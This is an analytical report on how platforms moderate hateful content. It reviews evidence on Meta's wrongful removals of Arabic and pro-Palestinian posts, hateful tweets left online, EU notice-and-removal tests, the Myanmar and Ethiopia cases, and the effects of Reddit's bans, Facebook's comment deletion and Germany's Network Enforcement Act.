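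Meta also punished violations of its rule on dangerous organisations more severely at the time than hate speech, with longer or additional restrictions, so a wrongful removal under that rule did more harm to the user. If a user didn't appeal, the false strike stayed on the account.

Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Since November 2024, it has sent potentially serious Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect. It declined to measure how much hateful content attacks each group, so it still can't tell whether antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts are becoming more common. It also dropped work on giving users more specific reasons for a strike, citing other priorities.

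### Removed posts about Palestine

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of posts that platforms had suppressed. It had received 1,285 reports by 28 November and judged 1,050 of them unjustified restrictions by Instagram or Facebook. All but one of the 1,050 involved peaceful support for the Palestinians. In December, Human Rights Watch called the suppression "systemic and global".

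The ratio of 1,049 to one doesn't measure how unequally Meta treated the two sides. People sent Human Rights Watch their own cases, most of them in English, and it said the distribution might not match the overall pattern. It also judged posts by international human rights law, not Meta's own rules, and some of the posts may have broken Meta's rule against praising designated groups, which Human Rights Watch thought was too broad.

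Many of the other removals were plainly mistakes under Meta's own rules. Meta most often cited spam as the reason, including for comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now". People post these slogans repeatedly, so filters for repetitive comments may have caught them. Meta also removed pictures of dead, fully clothed Palestinians as adult nudity. It cited its rules on hate speech, bullying and incitement much less often, and Human Rights Watch found those few removals clearly wrong. In over 300 cases, the user had no working way to appeal.

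An Instagram user posted a screenshot of a message from somebody who hoped that Hamas would rape and kill her, along with her angry reply. Instagram mistakenly removed the post and applied the wrong rule, its guidelines on violence and dangerous organisations. Meta had lowered its thresholds for the region that October, which may have made some removals more likely, but the evidence in the report doesn't link individual cases to that change.

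An earlier set of posts, collected in May and June 2021, comes closer to a test of Facebook's decisions. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and received 448 usable ones. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, they had ten Arab annotators judge each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without telling them that Facebook had removed it. The annotators found no violation in 59% of their judgements. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found a violation in 33%.

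The 59% is not Facebook's error rate, because users chose which deletions to submit, and 93% of them considered Facebook "highly biased". The annotators' summary also included a ban on praising terrorist groups but did not list the groups Facebook meant. One submitted post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook may well have removed it correctly under a rule that the annotators interpreted differently.

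Annotators mostly agreed with Facebook about posts that attacked Jews, Indians or atheists as groups, but mostly disagreed with it about posts that supported Palestinian organisations. One deletion looks like a mistake about hateful content. The deleted post warned that ignorant Muslim women mean an ignorant nation and urged people to seek knowledge. Magdy and colleagues suggest that Facebook's software classified this support for women's education as an attack on women.

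| Evidence | What it covers | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| BSR | Meta's internal data and individual cases, May 2021 | Mainly dangerous organisations, and violence and incitement |
| Human Rights Watch | 1,050 restrictions, October and November 2023 | Spam most often, also dangerous organisations, nudity and graphic violence; hate speech rarely |
| Magdy and colleagues | 448 deleted Arabic posts, collected in 2021 | Not recorded; 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian resistance groups and their leaders, 28% Jews or Zionism |

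The same difficulty affects complaints from 2026. In *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, Wallace (2026) reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions that autumn on an American protest coalition, a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The number may have risen partly because more people reported to the group. Neither source states which rules Meta applied, so these cases reveal little about hateful content.

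### Are these mistakes the price of catching threats?

Supporters of strict enforcement can reply that no system catches every threat without also catching some innocent posts. This is true of a given classifier, because raising its threshold removes fewer harmless posts but misses more hateful ones.

Meta's experience in 2025 partly supports the argument. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported cutting its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Over the same quarter, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on Facebook, which Meta attributed to its changes to reduce mistakes. Prevalence stayed roughly level in most other areas. The 75% is a drop in the number of mistakes, which also falls when a company removes less content.

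Some mistaken removals have nothing to do with the threshold. Hiding #AlAqsa from search, for example, caught no threats. Xia and colleagues reduced the errors on African American English with little loss of accuracy, so at least some of those errors weren't needed for accurate detection. BSR's report shows that heavy removal and missed threats can occur together, since in May 2021 Meta wrongly removed Arabic posts and also left up incitement against Israelis. The report doesn't show how much more incitement would have stayed up if Meta had removed less.

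Threats are also a small part of hateful content. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that about 11,000 hateful original tweets a day in their eight languages were violent, or one in twenty. A company can set a lower threshold for removing threats than for removing insults, because a missed threat can do more harm. The need to catch threats justifies accepting more mistakes about threats, but it is a poor reason to delete other posts, such as a drag artist's joke about himself.

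Tonneau and colleagues argue that software without human review removes more permitted posts and leaves more hateful ones up. They recommend using software to rank posts and having people make the decisions. For posts that insult without threatening, Luther and colleagues suggest instead letting users choose filters that apply only to their own accounts. The activists they surveyed wanted to be able to find and restore anything the filters had hidden by mistake.

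## Hateful posts left up

The companies do not publish what share of hateful posts they catch, so outsiders have to estimate how many stay up. Some researchers have labelled a random sample of posts and checked later which were gone. Others have reported hateful posts themselves and counted the companies' responses.

### One day of tweets, five months later

The most thorough check of the first kind covers Twitter, which still gave researchers wide access to its data in 2022. Tonneau and colleagues used a collection that captured tweets about ten minutes after they were posted. From one day in September 2022, they took 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They took another 15,000 per language, giving tweets with more likes, replies and shares a higher chance of selection. Matching samples from the United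 States, India, Nigeria and Kenya brought the total to 540,000. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's own rule, and the lead author rechecked every tweet that any of them had called hateful.

The random samples in the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets. Five months later, in February 2023, the researchers checked Twitter's database to see which of them still existed. About 80% were still online, and 144 (20.4%) were gone.

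Twitter was probably responsible for removing only part of the 20%. It had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets. The other 11.8% had been deleted individually, and the data don't show whether by Twitter or by the author. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of the users who didn't.

| Type of tweet | Gone after five months | Extra chance of removal compared with neutral tweets |
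|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 20% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Adult content | 50% | 17 percentage points |
| Scam | 56% | 29 percentage points |

The last column allows for differences in language, account age, number of followers and similar factors. In other versions of the calculation, the extra chance of removal for hateful tweets was as high as 2.8 percentage points. In the samples from the four countries it was 5.5 points, but nearly all of that came from India. Twitter might have removed so many more scams because scam accounts are often automated and easy to suspend in bulk, but when the researchers allowed for signs of automation, the gap between scams and neutral tweets shrank by only about a quarter.

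Of the 60 hateful tweets that called for or threatened violence, 12 had been removed, the same one in five as for the other hateful tweets. One that stayed up compared Muslims to pigs and told readers to hunt them. With only 60 such tweets, the study could not have detected a difference smaller than about 15 percentage points, so Twitter may have given violent tweets slightly higher priority. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were removed about as often as those that only one had.

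In the eight languages, hateful tweets with more early engagement were slightly less likely to have disappeared, while in the four countries there was no clear relationship between early engagement and disappearance.

The researchers could not measure everything Twitter did. Twitter could also demote tweets, and they had no view counts. Violent tweets drew no less engagement than comparable ones, but the researchers measured engagement only in the first ten minutes, so they would have missed any later demotion. They also couldn't count tweets that Twitter deleted before they were collected. To test for such deletions, they searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing Jews, black people or Muslims, and found five sincere ones. Twitter's filters therefore missed some explicit threats, but the researchers could not tell how many the filters had already caught.

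Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, about five weeks after the sampled day. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the old management, since most removals happen in the first weeks. The new management restored some suspended accounts, but none of the sampled hateful tweets came from accounts on a published list of those restored. The sample is still narrow, covering one day of text on one platform, and that day could be unusual. But the only earlier estimate for Twitter that they found, by Rafael Jiménez-Durán, was lower, with 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 gone after a month. The leaked estimate that Facebook acted on 3 to 5% of hate also suggests that Twitter was not exceptional.

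Germany's Network Enforcement Act, then still in force, made no visible difference. Of the 74 hateful German tweets, 12 (16%) were gone, no higher a share than in the other languages.

### Could reviewers have found them?

Tonneau and colleagues then asked whether Twitter had missed the tweets because software can't find them. No threshold on any public classifier they tested gave both high precision and high recall, partly because the classifiers confused rude tweets with hateful ones. Perspective did best in all eight languages, but its average precision, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.31 in French to 0.02 in Turkish.

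The same scores were much better for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. Reviewers who read only the tweets in that top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read at random.

The researchers simulated a queue of this kind. Each tweet gets a rank from its classifier score and its early engagement:

rank = score × ln(1 + likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes)

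A tweet with a score of 0.6 and 50 interactions gets a priority of 2.4, and one with a score of 0.9 and two interactions gets 1.0, so reviewers see the more popular tweet first even though it is less certain to be hateful. A tweet with no interactions gets a priority of zero, however hateful it is. This matters little if the aim is to reduce what people see, because two thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement and the most popular 11% drew 80% of all engagement with hateful tweets.

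The simulation assumes that three people judge each tweet and that each person judges 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. The number of tweets a team can decide in a day is then

reviewers × 100 × 8 ÷ 3

About 31% of X's manual decisions in 2024 concerned hateful content, so perhaps 25 of its 81 German-speaking reviewers worked on it. They could review about 6,700 tweets a day, or roughly one in 200 German tweets posted. On average across the six languages for which X published staff numbers, its teams would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Nearly all of the benefit was in English, French and German, because the Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese teams were too small to make much difference.

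The researchers next calculated the cost of preventing 80% of the engagement, using wages of $20 an hour for English and less for languages spoken mainly in poorer countries. They compared this cost with Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost with three reviewers per tweet, 100 tweets an hour | 1.3% of revenue (about $66 million) | $21 million | 7.9% of revenue (about $400 million) |
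| Yearly cost with one reviewer per tweet, 200 tweets an hour | 0.2% of revenue | $3.4 million | 1.3% of revenue |
| Largest fine | 10% of revenue (UK Online Safety Act) | €50 million (Network Enforcement Act) | No single law covers all eight |

The German figure would pay for about 470 full-time reviewers, compared with the 25 or so that X seems to have had. For reviewers to see 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that nobody reacts to, would cost 16.6% of revenue for the eight languages.

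Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hateful posts stay up because of how companies spend their money, not because of technical limits. The figures support this for English and German. The conclusion is less convincing for Arabic and Turkish, which account for much of the total cost for all eight languages because the software ranks tweets in them so badly. For those two languages, a company would need either many more reviewers or a better classifier.

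The comparison with fines also makes the argument look stronger than it is. A company weighs the fine it expects, not the largest one a court could impose, and regulators have rarely fined anyone over hateful posts. The fines are also for failing to deal with illegal content, while some of the tweets broke only Twitter's own rule. The simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to choose tweets for review and to measure what review would prevent, but that engagement has already happened by the time the tweets are chosen. The estimate therefore holds only if tweets that are popular early also get most of the later engagement. It also counts only wages, leaving out the cost of managers, training and offices.

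### Reporting posts and waiting

Several organisations have tested how platforms respond when people report hateful posts. The largest test is part of the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech. From early November to mid-December 2025, non-profit and public bodies searched for posts that they believed were illegal in their countries, reported them and recorded the outcome. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) calls this "mystery shopping". All 12 companies and services that had signed the code agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant reports.

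Forty-one organisations in 24 countries sent the platforms 3,356 notices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), the platforms removed 60.6% of the reported posts and reviewed 57.7% of the notices within 24 hours. The code's minimum is to review half of the notices in that time, and the companies had promised to aim for two thirds.

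Every platform tested except X disputed many of the notices or classed them as errors, often because the organisation had used the wrong reporting channel. TikTok accepted 241 of its 362 notices as valid. It said it removed 83.8% of posts reported through its channel for designated organisations and 67.7% of those reported through the ordinary one. Including the rejected notices would probably lower both figures.

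INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, coordinated the exercise. It published separate figures from most of its members, covering more than 2,000 cases (INACH, 2026).

| Platform | Removed after an ordinary user's report | Removed after a trusted partner's report | Assessed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 62% | 67% | 77% |
| Facebook | 60% | 36% | 72% |
| X | about half | 53% | 55% |
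| Instagram | 39% | 17% | 82% |
| YouTube | 27% | no data | 20% |

A trusted partner is an organisation with its own reporting channel. Surprisingly, Facebook and Instagram removed a smaller share of posts reported this way than of posts reported through the ordinary channel. The organisations may have sent different kinds of post through each channel, and the report doesn't compare matching posts. The Slovak group digiQ, an INACH member, found the opposite in its own 2025 test. In INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, the expert channels led to the removal of over 85% of illegal posts, while Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary users' notices. TikTok assessed ordinary notices in a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the posts up.

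Some outcomes are also hard to classify. X often blocked a post only in the country where someone had reported it, and Meta often limited a post's visibility instead of deleting it. INACH's members couldn't always tell whether a post had been removed everywhere or only hidden from them.

In earlier rounds of the same programme, the share of notices reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4% in 2020 to 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). Removals fell from 71% to 62.5%, then rose to 63.6%. The Commission has since changed its method so much that it warns against comparing the 57.7% for 2025 with these earlier figures. INACH found that its members' results were considerably better than the year before.

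The Anti-Defamation League's test of Instagram had a much worse result. *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* describes how researchers anonymously reported 150 accounts and 103 posts between 14 January and 17 February 2026, then waited two weeks in each case. Instagram removed 11 accounts and eight posts, about 7% of the total. For 20 of the accounts, it replied that its reviewers were concentrating on the most severe cases and could not look at the report.

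The researchers chose the 253 items from networks they already followed: supporters of the white supremacist Nick Fuentes, supporters of designated terrorist organisations, and sellers of goods with Nazi symbols. The 7% therefore covers terrorism and merchandise as well as hateful posts, and nobody outside ADL checked whether each item broke a rule. ADL blames the changes Meta made in January 2025, but has no similar earlier test for comparison.

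In *ADL says that Instagram removed just 7% of extremist content it reported*, Bandler quotes a Meta spokesman who said that more than two thirds of the items were gone before the report came out and that some broke no rule. Both the 7% figure and Meta's reply can be right, because ADL sent Meta the whole list directly on 30 March. If Meta removed most of the items after it received the list, this suggests that most of them did break its rules and that ordinary reports had failed to get them removed. That is a serious weakness for a company that now relies on users' reports for less severe violations.

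The three main tests give such different figures largely because they started with different posts.

| Test | How the sample was chosen | Who decided that a post was hateful or illegal | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues | Random tweets from one day; 706 were hateful | Trained native speakers, using Twitter's rule | 20% in five months |
| EU monitoring | 3,356 notices about posts that expert bodies looked for and reported | The reporting bodies, using national law | 60.6% |
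| ADL | 253 accounts and posts from known extremist networks | ADL's own researchers | 7% in two weeks |

The EU figure measures what happens after an expert reports a post, but most hateful posts may never be reported. If users reported 5% of hateful posts and a platform removed 60% of those, reports would lead to the removal of only 3% of hateful posts. Neither the EU test nor disputes at Appeals Centre Europe can measure the share of hateful posts that a platform misses, because the people who complain choose the posts.

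A hand-picked sample can make hateful posts look more common than they are. The EU's rights agency, FRA, reported in 2023 that human coders judged 53% of 1,500 posts hateful, although moderation tools had already assessed them. Those posts can't be typical of what users see, because fewer than one in 300 random tweets was hateful in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

### Languages with little enforcement

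Training a classifier and hiring reviewers who understand local slang and politics cost about as much for a small language as for a large one, but the small language brings in less advertising money. Users can also hide an insult from detection software by changing its spelling, and these changes are harder to catch in a language the software barely covers.

Maltese is an official EU language, so its speakers have the same rights under the Digital Services Act as German speakers. In the 2025 monitoring exercise, the platforms removed no text or video in Maltese, according to INACH, even when the people reporting it added a translation. INACH attributes this to a lack of Maltese data, made worse by typing errors that people who don't speak the language can't decipher. Maltese also had the highest share of automated removals on Facebook in the EU that were later reversed, so weak software can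 both miss hateful posts and remove acceptable ones in the same language.

Moderation has gaps in larger languages too. Meta, for example, had no Hebrew classifier in May 2021. Twitter would have needed at least ten times as many reviewers for Arabic as for German to reduce engagement with hateful tweets by a similar amount. Such gaps are hard to measure on other platforms. INACH examined the companies' EU transparency reports and found none that broke down hate speech enforcement by country or by the group attacked.

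In Sri Lanka, anti-Muslim posts spread on Facebook before and during riots in 2018 that killed three people. Meta hired the consultancy Article One to examine its role. According to APC, a network that campaigns for digital rights, Article One found that the company had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the majority language. Meta apologised two years after the riots.

More staff who speak the language would not solve every case. APC also describes a 2024 test in which Meta approved 14 of 22 advertisements that attacked Muslims in India, some of them in English. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had been reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to politicians of India's ruling party.

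#### Myanmar

Myanmar is the best-documented case of hateful posts being left up. In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, fled a campaign of violence by the army. Facebook had been slow to hire reviewers who could read Burmese posts attacking the Rohingya.

The mandate of the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar included hate speech. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the crisis there, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). He was speaking of social media in general, though people often quote the phrase as a finding about Facebook. He added that in Myanmar the two were the same thing.

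The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes consistent patterns of serious abuses. The mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses, according to Stephanie Nebehay, and called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", though it had improved in the months before the report. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", in a country where most users treat it as the whole internet. The mission did not measure how much violence the posts caused. According to CyberScoop, it asked for an independent investigation of Facebook's role.

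On the day the mission published its findings, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, the army's television network and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers. It admitted that it had been "too slow to act" (Opinio Juris, *The Role of Social Media is Significant*, 2018). That November it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR. Warofka (2018), writing for the company in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, agreed with BSR that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence offline.

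The consultancy BSR also pointed to other causes in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), describing a country with a weak rule of law where most people were still learning to judge what they read online. Facebook's admission is therefore about what it failed to prevent, and leaves open how much difference faster removal would have made. Facebook (2018) later added to its page on the assessment that it had begun giving UN investigators data it had preserved from 2018.

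#### Ethiopia

During the war that began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, Facebook users posted calls for violence against several ethnic groups. Posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of supporting the rebels, and gunmen shot him dead outside his home in November 2021. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he reported the posts and accuses Facebook of acting too late. Meta disputes the accusation.

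In December 2022 the son and other claimants sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor's staff reviewed posts from Ethiopia. They argued that Meta had too few reviewers for Ethiopia's languages and that its ranking software spread hateful posts further. Meta answered that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement, that it invests heavily in finding them, and that it employs people with local knowledge. It also argued that Kenyan courts had no power to hear the case, but in April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that they did.

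## What happened when enforcement was tightened or loosened

Nobody can rerun the war in Ethiopia with faster removals. Researchers who want to know what removal achieves therefore look for changes that affected some users or places and not others. They often subtract one change from another, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, among those affected) − (after − before, in a comparison group)

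Studies of bans and laws usually compare the affected users with a similar group. If hateful posts fall by 30% among users of a closed forum and by 10% among similar users elsewhere, researchers attribute the other 20 percentage points to the closure, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The best-known counts of hateful posts on X after 2022 and on Facebook after January 2025 have a much weaker comparison group or none.

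### Two forums that Reddit closed in 2015

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking pictures of overweight people that had more than 150,000 subscribers. That August it closed a forum for racist abuse of black people that had over 20,000 subscribers. Only the second forum's content was hateful as Reddit now defines it, since body weight isn't a protected characteristic.

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, followed everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum, 22,211 people in the first and 3,347 in the second. They paired each person with a user who had not posted there, chosen from the other forums that these people visited most, several of which were just as hostile. The two users in each pair had accounts of about the same age, with similar numbers of posts and similar scores from other users' votes.

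To measure abuse, the researchers used a program to pick the 100 words that most distinguished each forum from Reddit as a whole. They kept only those used mostly as insults, 18 for the first forum and 23 for the second. The table shows how far the gap between each forum's users and their counterparts shrank, and how many people in each group left.

| | r/fatpeoplehate | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
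| Fall in the gap, insults only | 91% | 81% |
| Fall in the gap, all 100 words | 82% | 59% |
| Stopped posting: forum's users / counterparts | 21.2% / 10.5% | 19.3% / 15.7% |
| Deleted their account: forum's users / counterparts | 12.0% / 11.2% | 21.3% / 13.4% |

Many of the users who stayed on Reddit became more active in other forums. Neither these newcomers nor the regulars in those forums used significantly more of the listed words afterwards, so the abuse had not simply moved elsewhere on the site.

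The fall of 80% or more probably overstates how much people changed. The word lists came from the forums' own vocabulary, and people who lose a place to discuss a subject will use its jargon less even if their views stay the same. The researchers didn't count racist posts that contained none of the 23 words, and they couldn't trace any new accounts people may have opened.

Others moved to Voat, a rival site where people had set up replacements for both forums. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate there. They concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but probably didn't make the internet as a whole less hateful.

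### Deleting single comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines a more common and less drastic kind of enforcement than closing a forum, in which a classifier deletes single comments. The study covers 412 million public comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. The classifier enforced Facebook's rule on violence and incitement, so the results apply to hateful content only by analogy.

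Facebook hid a comment if its score passed one threshold and deleted it if the score passed a higher one. A comment just above the deletion threshold is almost the same as one just below it, so any sudden difference in what happens next is probably due to the deletion. The jump isn't clean, because user reports and other systems also affect what Facebook removes. The researchers corrected for this with a division:

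effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold

For example, if the share of comments that Facebook deletes jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and users just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations in the following week, then the effect of one deletion is 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations. In the table, a violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted, and a short thread is one that had at most 20 comments at the time of the deletion.

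| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Violations by a first-time offender in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Posts and comments by a first-time offender in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |

Deleting a comment roughly halved the author's violations over the next week. After three or four weeks, these people were no longer clearly writing less, but they still broke the rules less often. Other people in short threads also committed fewer violations, perhaps because they had no threat to answer. In longer threads, deletion had no detectable effect.

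Hiding a comment on Facebook had no detectable effect on anyone's later behaviour. This matters for X, which now often limits a hateful post's reach instead of deleting it. Hiding still spares other people from seeing the comment. Facebook also hid only comments that scored lower than those it deleted, so hiding worse comments might have had more effect.

The measure of success has a weakness, because Facebook's own software helped decide what counted as a later violation. A user who learned to spell a threat so that the classifier missed it would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. However, the researchers compared deletion with hiding, since Facebook already hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so deletion may have a larger effect when compared with doing nothing.

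### Germany's law and hateful tweets

Germany's Network Enforcement Act exposed large platforms to fines from January 2018. Austrians use the same sites in the same language, but Austria had no such law at the time. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) uses a sample of Twitter followers of two far-right parties, the Alternative for Germany (AfD) and Austria's Freedom Party. Andres and Slivko located 1,337 people who had tweeted during the study period, and compared those in Germany with those in Austria and other countries.

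After the law, the German users posted about 10% fewer hateful tweets on migration and related subjects than the comparison predicted, or roughly one fewer insulting tweet per person every two months. Their tweets on other subjects didn't change. The researchers drew their sample in May 2020, so it leaves out people whose accounts Twitter had already closed.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee. They measured each tweet's toxicity with Perspective and compared hostile users with other users in the German refugee debate before and after October 2017, when the Network Enforcement Act took effect.

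| Users whom the researchers treated as hostile | Fall in toxicity | Fall relative to the average before the law |
|---|---|---|
| The quarter whose tweets had been most toxic before the law | 0.073 | 19% |
| Followers of the AfD | 0.018 | 5% |

Perspective scored a sentence demanding that "refugee scum" leave Germany at 0.92 and the same demand without the insult at 0.84, so a fall of 0.073 is about the difference between the two.

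The 19% estimate for the most toxic quarter of users is probably too high. Some users will have been in that group because they were unusually angry in the months before the law, and they would tend to calm down even without it. The 5% estimate for AfD followers largely avoids this problem because the researchers didn't choose them by how they tweeted. The same effect may explain why the two studies disagree. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the most toxic users became milder on every subject, while Andres and Slivko found a change only on migration and related subjects.

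AfD followers might also have calmed down because the federal election campaign ended on 24 September 2017, a week before the study's "after" period began. But their toxicity had moved in parallel with other users' before the law, and the gap between the two groups lasted until the end of 2018, which is a long time for a post-election calm.

Twitter's archive contains only the tweets that survived, so these data don't show how much of the fall came from deletion and how much from people holding back. Compared with other users' tweets about refugees, those of hostile users also came to mention rape and terrorism less and integration more. Discussing a terrorist attack is legal, so the law may have discouraged some permitted speech along with the abuse. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, accept that removing posts may distort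 debate and suggest using language models to soften hateful wording instead.

### Germany's law and attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also tested whether the law reduced violence. They used records of 10,080 incidents against refugees, including 7,814 cases of damage to refugees' homes and 1,693 assaults. If hateful posts encourage attacks, a law against the posts should reduce attacks most in municipalities where many people see them. The researchers measured exposure to the posts by the number of AfD Facebook followers per head in 4,466 municipalities.

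After the law, incidents fell by 1% more for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of extra AfD followers in a town. Towns with many followers therefore improved only slightly more than ordinary ones. Before the law, towns with many and few followers had followed similar trends. The result held after accounting for each town's AfD vote, internet access and number of refugees.

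The 1% is a difference between towns, so it doesn't give the law's total effect on the country. To estimate that, the researchers built an artificial Germany from a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose combined past hate crime figures resembled Germany's. After the law, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the artificial one. This estimate is less certain, because it rests on one country and on figures that governments record in different ways.

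Incidents with several attackers fell about twice as much as those with one. In a large household survey, social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve relative to those of non-users. Jiménez Durán and colleagues infer that the law made it harder to organise attacks online but didn't change people's minds. That is plausible, but attacks had been falling sharply since early 2016 as fewer refugees arrived, which makes a small additional fall hard to isolate.

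### Did German companies delete too much?

The first reports under the German law gave little support to the prediction that companies would delete nearly everything users complained about. HIIG reported that Twitter acted on about 11% of the items reported to it. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremism, found that Google and Twitter had rejected almost four fifths of complaints and that the law had not changed their behaviour much. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the deletions were right, but companies panicking about fines would have rejected far fewer complaints.

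The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, collected nearly 1.3 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023 for its report *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). Within two weeks, 43,497 of the comments had disappeared, and legal experts assessed whether the deleted comments had broken national law.

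| | Facebook comments deleted | Of these, lawful | YouTube comments deleted | Of these, lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The think tank suggested that fear of Germany's fines might explain why nearly all the deleted German comments were lawful. But it couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted them. Some of the lawful comments, such as spam, will have broken the platforms' own rules.

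The high percentage of deleted comments that were lawful is less striking than it looks, because almost all comments are lawful and even random deletion would remove almost only lawful ones. Facebook pages in Germany lost a smaller share of their comments than those in France, which is the opposite of what over-removal under the German law would produce. YouTube channels lost the largest share in Germany, but without figures from before 2018, nobody can tell whether the law was the reason.

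### X after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. That December he wrote that views of hate speech "continue to decline", even though the site was gaining users. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues tested this claim in *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), as far as they could with English posts from January 2022 to June 2023.

They sampled five short periods a day and collected posts that contained a word from a list of slurs and similar terms. They kept posts that Perspective scored at 0.7 or more for toxicity and dropped sexually explicit ones. In a check of 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were abusive. For comparison, they collected posts that contained common words such as "thing". The table gives their weekly estimates.

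| | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +260% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

The site's growth explains little of the rise in hateful posts, but more of the rise in likes. Hickey and colleagues put the increase in likes on ordinary posts at 4% in their introduction and 24% in their results, but their weekly averages rose from 64.0 million to 84.6 million, an increase of 32%.

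News events may also explain part of the increase. In April 2023, transphobic posts surged after the beer brand Bud Light ran an advertisement with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Excluding the worst week still left an overall increase of 44%. The rise began shortly before Musk took over, which weakens the case that his policies caused it. The researchers suggest that some users may have expected looser rules, and they don't claim that any particular decision at X caused the rise.

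Fewer deletions could account for only part of a 50% increase in hateful posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that a fifth of hateful tweets from September 2022 had disappeared after five months, some for reasons unrelated to Twitter's rules. If Twitter had deleted a fifth of hateful posts before the purchase and none afterwards, the number left online would have risen by a quarter. The rest of the increase would have to come from people writing more hateful posts, unless Twitter had been much quicker to delete tweets containing the slurs on Hickey and colleagues' list than other hateful tweets.

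Their list also captures a very small part of the hateful content. It matched a few thousand posts a week, while Tonneau and colleagues estimated about 225,000 hateful original tweets a day in eight languages. Hateful posts without slurs, such as the Cologne man's, may follow a different trend from posts that use them.

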